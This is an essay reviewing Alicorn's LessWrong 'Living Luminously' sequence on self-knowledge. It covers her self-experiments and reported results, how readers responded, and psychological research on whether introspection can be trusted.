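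None of these reports rules out confabulation, but that matters less when you bargain with a part of yourself than when you use it to explain your behavior. Promising yourself a free evening can get you through an afternoon's work whether or not your mind really has separate parts. But if you conclude from talking to Desire For Cake that it is really about loneliness, you are making a claim about causes, which you can test by checking whether you eat less cake in weeks when you see your friends. Therapists also work with parts, most famously in Internal Family Systems, which Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s. LessWrong's list of posts on *Subagents* has dozens of later ones, including Kaj Sotala's long 2019 reply to Eby.

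### Rigging the experiment

*Lampshading* is about how to test such claims. Writers "hang a lampshade" on an implausible plot turn by having a character remark on it, and Alicorn is similarly open about the flaws in her experiments. People who experiment on themselves know what they are testing and which result would support which theory, and they also produce the result. Scientists go to great lengths to avoid this, but Alicorn says it doesn't matter here because the aim is to change the trait as well as describe it.

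If your self-model predicts that you will yell at your cousin the next time she tracks mud across the carpet, and you think you shouldn't, you can make the model false by not yelling. A description like "used to yell" or "may yell if not careful" then fits you better. Alicorn adds that silently throwing the cousin out of the window would also falsify the model, so the experiment should wait if you can only avoid yelling by doing something worse.

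One quiet visit refutes only the claim that you always yell, but most people would say they usually yell. If you yell on four muddy visits out of five, there is a 20% chance that you will keep quiet next time without having changed. Five quiet visits in a row would be much better evidence, since the chance of that without any change is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000.

It is easier not to yell if you know what makes you do it. If the trigger is mud tracked into the house, you can prevent it, perhaps by putting slippers at the front door, or you can try to interrupt the process that leads from mud to yelling, which Alicorn calls "psychic surgery." She considers surgery harder but more stable. She can't say exactly how to do it because so much depends on the person, and she warns that a strategy may wear off.

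One reader agreed that it helps to find the cause. At ten, they were afraid of the dark and saw a psychologist, who asked where the fear came from. The reader listed a burglary, a war, their own imagination and some television series, and the fear went away. But they thought they might have just repeated what other people had said, which suggests that an explanation can help whether or not it is correct.

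Eva's story shows the whole procedure. She bursts into tears over hard problems at work and drama among her friends. She first asks whether she is sad, but rules this out because an exciting new project also made her cry. She then lists the occasions and compares them. She cries less when a project goes to a team than when it goes to her alone, and less when she only watches the drama than when her friends ask her for help. She concludes that the cause is the pressure to solve the problem herself.

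Now she arranges situations in her favor. When the boss gives her an assignment, she asks the employee next to her whether she can count on help if she needs it. When her friends fall out, she tries to put into words what the group already agrees on, so that she doesn't have to invent a solution. She cries less often, but responsibility still upsets her, so she thinks about why and looks for ways to feel just as supported when nobody is there to help. Eventually she is at little risk of crying. Just biting her lip might have gotten her through one meeting, but she would have felt the same pressure at the next.

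The trial shows that Eva can cry less. It is much weaker evidence that responsibility was the reason. An offer of help also makes a task easier. Her earlier comparison has the same flaw, because each member of a team has less to do than someone working alone. Maybe hard work makes her cry no matter who is responsible for it, or maybe asking a colleague gives her a minute to calm down.

To use invented numbers, suppose Eva thinks there is a 50% chance that her theory is right and a 50% chance that one of these others is. If hers is right, the arrangement has a 90% chance of working, and if it's wrong, still a 70% chance. Her confidence in her theory should rise only to about 56% (0.45 / 0.80) if the arrangement works, but drop to 25% (0.05 / 0.20) if it fails. So a failure in a rigged experiment is stronger evidence than a success. Alicorn says that readers may have to try several strategies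 before one works, and those who do should ask after each failure whether the theory behind it was wrong.

To learn more from her successes, Eva needs cases where the theories lead to different predictions. If she cries over an easy job that is hers alone but not over a hard one she shares, responsibility is the more likely cause. She may not care about the cause as long as the tears have stopped, but she will if she gets promoted and has nobody next to her to ask.

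### Alicorn's own results

Eva is fictional, and readers also wanted to know what the method had done for a real person. Morendil complained that *Living Luminously* had seemed to promise an account of Alicorn's own experience, and found it somewhat paradoxical that a series about self-awareness disclosed so little. Alicorn replied that advertising things she liked about herself would feel like bragging. She said that once she understood something she disliked, she could fix it, so it tended to be gone by then, and that the things she hadn't fixed would be bad advertising.

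Alicorn then bragged a little about her results. She said she had raised her happiness set point, the level her mood returns to when nothing special is happening. She could often get rid of a mood within moments if it was unpleasant, useless and not one she endorsed. She could also make herself like people on purpose, and had never failed when she tried very hard. One reader asked to hear about some failures, and NancyLebovitz wanted to see her work on a problem she hadn't yet solved, since details get smoothed out afterward. Alicorn wrote up two of the successes.

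*Ureshiku Naritai*, whose title is Japanese for "I want to become happy", is about the set point. Alicorn had a history of suicidal thoughts, and had kept going by imagining that her next diploma would heal her. Once she noticed this, it stopped working, and she decided that she had to become happier in order to live. She reconstructed the steps from memory:

1. She made her happiness her top priority. To do so, she had to give up the ideas that it was appropriate to feel bad most of the time and that she couldn't change her mood by thinking. A decade of antidepressants had made no difference that she could see, but her mood plainly varied with sleep, diet and activity.
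2. She relabeled her moods. Her usual level, which she calls 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, had seemed normal, so she did nothing about it. Now she treated it as a problem and reached for something cheap and easy, such as a favorite pair of socks or her collection of cute animal pictures. If that failed, she tried something else. She began to call 5 "normal", and used it as a base for things that take more effort, like artwork.
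3. She treated her mood as manageable and rearranged her life to suit it. She avoided alarm clocks, cut short conversations that drained her, and eventually dropped out of graduate school in the middle of a semester and moved across the country.

In the comments she called the new set point "still artificial", because it needed upkeep. Years later she wrote that she thought it had worked fine and that she was seldom sad, although she no longer did much to maintain her mood. She was also taking an antidepressant again, for her energy levels and a kind of anxiety.

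It seems that one person became much happier and stayed that way. We can't tell from her account which step did it, because she changed her sleep, her company, her work and her city along with her labels. Leaving graduate school might have been enough. She also assigned the numbers in hindsight, and people who have worked on themselves tend to remember their starting point as worse than it was. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross found that students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their old skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and believed they had improved although their grades hadn't.

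Research on happiness set points suggests that a rise as large as Alicorn's is unusual but possible. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen compared twins in *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (1996) and attributed most of the stable part of happiness to genes. They suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller. But Frank Fujita and Ed Diener, in *Life Satisfaction Set Point* (2005), used 17 years of German survey data and found that life satisfaction changed significantly for 24% of people between the first five years and the last five. For almost 9%, it changed by at least three points on a ten-point scale, the size of Alicorn's rise from 2 to 5. The comparison is rough, because that figure includes people who became less satisfied and life satisfaction isn't the same as mood.

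*On Enjoying Disagreeable Company* describes Alicorn's other success, coming to like people on purpose. She made up all the examples in it because she thought the people involved would be upset to learn she had done this. You start by listing what you dislike about the person, and remind yourself that no list is the whole person. When they do something annoying, you think of a circumstance that would explain it, such as a late night or a stressful phone call. This is meant to counter the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to blame other people's character for what their situation made them do. You also keep them out of roles that bring out their worst. For example, if someone's speeding terrifies you, you don't have them drive you to the airport, though you can still send them to the bank when it's about to close.

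Next you look for something to admire, even if it's only a haircut, and learn more about it. Finally, you spend time around the person and are considerate to them, for example by not tapping your fingers near them. Cognitive dissonance should then lead you to conclude that you like them at least a little, since you went to the trouble. *Liking a Person as a Function of Doing Him a Favour* (1969), by Jon Jecker and David Landy, offers some evidence for this last step. Students won money, and the experimenter then asked some of them to return it as a personal favor. Those students liked him more than the ones who kept their winnings did.

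Elsewhere in the sequence, Alicorn wants evidence from all sides, but here she tells readers to collect nice facts about a person, like a biographer afraid of a libel suit. To guard against self-deception, she insists that readers only keep the charitable explanations in mind as possibilities, without believing them. A commenter, JRM, still thought it was corrupting to overlook a bit of "light stealing", and that liking people because it is useful sounded like treating them as puppets. Alicorn answered that her family's Christmas presents are useful to her and no less affectionate for that. She also mentioned a friend whom she likes for his music recommendations but would never give her address, though she hadn't needed the method to like him. JRM replied that such liking might be sincere but would be shallower, since it would end when the person stopped being useful.

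One reader tried the method on people at work and almost enjoyed their company. Alicorn's own perfect record is hard to assess, because if she ever gave up on somebody, she could say she hadn't tried very hard. She warns that people who try this may mistake their own contempt for tolerance, and presumably she could do the same. A better test would be whether she still seeks these people out once she no longer has to be around them.

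## How readers received and used the sequence, and whether introspection can be trusted

Votes on LessWrong suggest that readers were more interested in Alicorn's own story than in her instructions. The introduction, *Living Luminously*, has about 100 points. After that the scores mostly fall, from 78 for the post on why anyone should want to be luminous to about 25 for *Lampshading*, with a brief recovery for *City of Lights*. Some decline is normal, because people drop out of any long series. But *Ureshiku Naritai*, the post that tells her own story, has 247 points and appeared just two days after *Lampshading*, so readers were still there.

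Alicorn noticed the decline and asked partway through whether she should stop. Readers told her to go on, and she then wondered why the post on catching thoughts was doing worse than the earlier ones. She thought people might not have read it yet, it might not be as good, or they might only give so many upvotes to a single series. One reader said the post was a checklist, which left little to discuss. Another said she had described a lot of work but nothing specific she had gained from it.

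Alicorn published *Seven Shiny Stories* that June because the sequence had proved too abstract. One commenter said it was the first luminosity post that made sense to them, and that the others made sense when they reread them. Another had followed the sequence from the start but ended up with "disconnected pieces of information" they couldn't apply. After reading the stories, they thought they were much more likely to use the techniques, but added that only their future behavior would show whether they were right.

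One reader would have preferred true stories to invented ones. Another replied that real life is messy, so true examples would be long and hard to follow, but still wanted some later on. The first reader had a point, since Alicorn decided that Eva would be right about why she cries. The stories make the steps much clearer, but they can't show how often a real person following those steps would reach the wrong conclusion.

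### What readers did with it

One reader tried the writing exercise from Alicorn's *The Spotlight*, typing a paragraph without stopping and then reading it as if a stranger had written it. They were surprised by how much the writer cared about other people's opinions, since their friends knew them as a clown who was happy to look ridiculous. They wisely wanted to find a way to confirm this. They had typed the paragraph for a public comment thread, and in it they mention wanting readers to see how smart they are, so the audience may have caused some of the concern that the exercise seemed to uncover.

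A user called Rain wrote a short play in a comment that earned as many points as Alicorn's post. Rain had resolved to value only what every intelligent being ought to value, couldn't find any such thing, and felt empty. In the play, Rain consults Omega, an all-knowing predictor from a philosophical thought experiment. Omega replies that Rain already has values, and offers a new laptop because Rain loves setting up computers. Rain then analyzed the script as if someone else had written it, and suggested that the author might be depressed and mistaking the emptiness for a value. Rain used the exercise very well, but had already been thinking about the problem for years and spent several hours on the comment.

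Another reader found that writing poetry helped them see connections they missed in prose, so they switched to it when they seemed to be skipping over certain thoughts. They also liked to draw, but learned nothing about their own mind from their drawings.

Dot's random text messages in *Seven Shiny Stories* inspired a reader to set up similar prompts by email. They were scheduled between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. with a random delay of 60 to 179 minutes between them, or about seven a day. The reader planned to try this for a few days and report back.

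Groups also took up the sequence. One in Durham, North Carolina, began it at a coffee shop on 11 April 2013, and two weeks later covered the next three posts on collecting evidence. For a follow-up on 20 June, after everyone had had a month or more to practice, the organizers invited members to discuss what they had learned, "or didn't learn", and what difference it had made. The Chicago Rationality Reading Group started on the introductory posts in February 2017. People therefore still thought the sequence worth discussing seven years after it was published, but these announcements don't show whether it helped them.

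A few readers did report lasting benefits. One was unimpressed at first, but on rereading the posts realized that they had absorbed the advice and "actually fixed some problems" by using it. Another, who had independently worked out similar techniques and used them to become happier, later deleted part of their comment because it had proved "extremely premature". Years later, a commenter who disliked almost everything about the rationalist community, including the idea of having one, still counted the luminosity sequence among the good things to come out of LessWrong.

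### Bella's notebooks

By August 2010 Alicorn was also publishing *Luminosity*, a novel-length retelling of *Twilight*, Stephenie Meyer's vampire romance. LessWrong's summary, *Luminosity fanfiction*, describes its heroine, Bella, as a "self-awareness-junkie" who writes down everything that crosses her mind. In the *Luminosity Twilight fanfic discussion thread*, one reader said the novel had finally persuaded them to read the sequence, which they had taken for new-age self-help. Another thought the novel advertised Alicorn's ideas well because Bella is a believable 17-year-old rather than a prodigy, and holds her own among powerful vampires through introspection and problem-solving. Later posts use the word "luminosity" less, so some people may know it mainly from the novel.

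Alicorn had trouble making Bella stand out as luminous. She explained that fictional characters are already more luminous than real people, because authors know what is in their characters' minds and let the characters know it too. She gave Bella the notebooks partly to make her greater luminosity visible.

This gave a reader the idea of narrating their own thoughts in the third person, like an author. They decided beforehand that the experiment would fail if it turned up nothing surprising, and then used it on their shyness. They concluded that they had trouble finding topics in common with strangers and were paralyzed by wanting nobody to dislike them. It helped to explain themselves clearly to an imaginary listener and ask at each step whether the explanation was true. The third person turned out to be unnecessary. Setting a standard in advance was a good idea, but surprise is a weak standard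 because a false explanation can be surprising too. The reader also planned to let more of their quirks show, which would be a better test. If fear of being disliked was the problem, conversations should get easier once they stopped trying to please everyone.

### The case against looking inward

A commenter raised the main objection on the sequence's first day, saying that psychologists dispute whether introspection is a good source of self-knowledge and that the evidence the commenter had seen was mostly against it. The commenter thought people would understand themselves better if they ignored introspection and judged themselves as they judge others, by visible behavior.

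Under the fourth post, another reader said that psychologists had already tried introspection and failed, because what their subjects reported depended on the theory their laboratory favored. This reader blamed the Gestalt psychologists, but the description fits an earlier dispute better. In the 1900s, observers in Oswald Külpe's laboratory in Würzburg reported thoughts without images, while Edward Titchener's observers at Cornell kept finding images or other sensations. Nobody could observe another person's thoughts directly to check which reports were right.

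One answer, from the comments on Alicorn's introduction, is that other people can't check what you observe in your own mind but can check what you predict from it. That is true, and it supports much of her method. But accurate predictions don't show that introspection contributed anything, because a housemate might have made the same ones.

The best-known evidence for the objection is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

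Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard a situation described tended to guess the same causes that participants gave for their own behavior. They concluded that participants were relying on the same everyday theories about people as the outsiders, rather than observing the causes, and that when participants were right, it was because the theory happened to fit.

The stocking experiment proves somewhat less than people often think. Ben Newell and David Shanks argue in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one if it seemed no worse. These shoppers would have been judging by quality, and position would only have determined which pair came last. Still, they couldn't have explained why they chose that particular pair.

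Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed the same thing more startlingly in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Otherwise they usually confabulated, unknowingly giving reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

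Asking for reasons can even do harm. In *Effects of Analyzing Reasons on Attitude–Behavior Consistency* (1984), Wilson, Dana Dunn and colleagues asked some members of dating couples to list reasons for how their relationship was going before they rated it. The ratings of people who hadn't listed reasons were much better at predicting which couples were still together months later. One of Alicorn's sample questions is why you spend time with a particular person and whether that is a good reason. If the reasons that come to mind are just the ones easiest to put into words, you could talk yourself out of a good friendship.

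### Do other people know better?

These experiments show that people often misjudge causes, but not that an outsider would do better. Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl tested whether outsiders are more accurate in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008). For four days, about 80 students wore a recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every twelve and a half minutes. The students, and people who knew them well, had estimated how often the students did 25 everyday things, such as talking on the phone or watching television. On average, the two sets of estimates were about equally accurate. Each had a correlation of roughly 0.25 with the recordings, where 1 would be perfect, and each often added information the other lacked.

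The commenter who wanted to ignore introspection probably went too far, but friends are worth asking too. Whose judgment is better depends on the question. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Vazire found that people were better than their friends at judging their own anxiety and self-esteem, while friends were better at judging how intelligent and creative they were. Friends can't see worry very well, and few people are impartial about their own intelligence.

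### Can people learn to look better?

Alicorn, who doesn't trust beginners' introspection either, could accept all of this and reply that the participants were untrained. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues offer some support in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013). They repeated the swapped-photograph experiment, but had an expert interviewer help participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

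Careful questions about a single recent event greatly improved participants' ability to notice that they had the wrong photograph. The interviews were much like the live conversations in which Alicorn had her early successes. But participants could notice the wrong photograph without knowing why they had picked the right one. The interview also made them spend longer on each choice, so they may just have remembered the face better. And they had an expert to help them, while Alicorn's readers have to interview themselves.

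More recent research suggests that even untrained people know more about some of their choices than Nisbett and Wilson's work implies. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies to watch. Each option had nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

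The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for movies. Without the people who had looked at only one attribute, which is easy to report, the figures were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also showed the choices to observers and paid them for accurate estimates of the weights. The observers did worse than the choosers, so the choosers knew something that their behavior alone didn't reveal. It might have been what they generally like in a home, rather than anything they noticed while choosing. The choosers were much less accurate about their method, such as whether they had weighed everything or taken a shortcut.

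These results are compatible with the stocking study, because people choosing a home were thinking about the nine attributes in front of them, while the shoppers weren't thinking about the position of the stockings. It seems that people can often say how much they care about something they are considering, but not whether something they never considered has influenced them. If so, a reader of Alicorn's posts can probably trust the feeling that quiet matters more to them than a big kitchen. They should be more suspicious of the feeling that they snapped at a colleague because the colleague was rude, since the cause may have been a bad night's sleep.

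Practice might bring more of these influences into view. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, compares people's ignorance of their own thinking to a famous experiment in which viewers busy with another task fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though the gorilla is easy to see if you look for it. Morris suggests that people could likewise notice many mental events if they looked for them. For example, someone asked how common murders are may try to think of cases and judge by how easily they come to mind. With attention, they might catch themselves doing this, although they still wouldn't know how their memory finds the cases. Alicorn's project depends on people being able to notice mental events in this way, but Morris says there is very little direct evidence that they can, and that cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness training mostly take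 it for granted.

### How much of the method survives

Alicorn's advice depends less on introspection than the objection assumes. She starts with outside sources and friends, and she gives far more weight to what people do than to what they intend. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning's *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000) shows why intentions can mislead. Before a charity flower sale, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil, but only 43% did. They guessed that 56% of their fellow students would buy one, so they would have predicted their own behavior better by assuming they were like everyone else.

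Alicorn's prompts and written notes also help, because they leave less time for memory to distort an experience. Since she wants a self-model to make predictions, a person who writes those predictions down can catch a bad model no matter where it came from.

However, people record in a diary only what they think might matter, so a shopper who doesn't suspect that position matters won't write it down. If she did, and had the same tendency as the group, she would need about 60 choices to have a good chance of noticing it. She would choose the pair on the right about 24 times in those 60, compared with 15 by chance. Reading psychology first, as Alicorn recommends, can suggest what else to record, but only if someone has already discovered the effect.

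The objection still applies to keeping whatever sounds right in a personality test and to accepting a sub-agent's explanation of why you do something. The weakest part is Alicorn's hope that readers will eventually become luminous enough to detect causes directly. The shoppers and the people holding the wrong photograph did not realize they were guessing. Someone with years of practice might feel just as certain and be right more often, but they would still have to check their explanations.

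### The second edition

In March 2012 Alicorn asked LessWrong to recommend reading on introspection. She thought she might give up, or write a second edition of the sequence that drew on the literature. If things went really well, she would be able to sort about 90% of people into categories, each with its own simple steps for becoming luminous. She asked for volunteers to test the steps, and for a few other people to check her methods first. Readers suggested Nisbett and Wilson's paper, Seneca on anger, a Buddhist meditation manual, and Focusing, a psychotherapy technique for attending to vague bodily feelings.

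One commenter warned that unless Alicorn reviewed the literature systematically, she would only be practicing confirmation bias, because she had put a lot of work into the sequence and would be tempted to collect whatever agreed with it. If she found contrary evidence and dropped the project, nobody would hear about it.

Alicorn answered that she was looking for contradictions, especially where people's minds differ in ways she hadn't allowed for, and that there would be no point in a second edition that said the same as the first. She thought the first was "actually pretty bad" and found it embarrassing. She said she didn't have much of a theory to confirm, because the sequence was mostly about what worked for her. That is a little too modest, since she also makes general claims that research could disprove, for instance that writing an idea down makes it harder to fool yourself. The commenter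 said they had overestimated her optimism and wished her success.

The second edition doesn't seem to have appeared. In June 2026, the sequence's index still listed only the original posts and the bonus posts from 2010.
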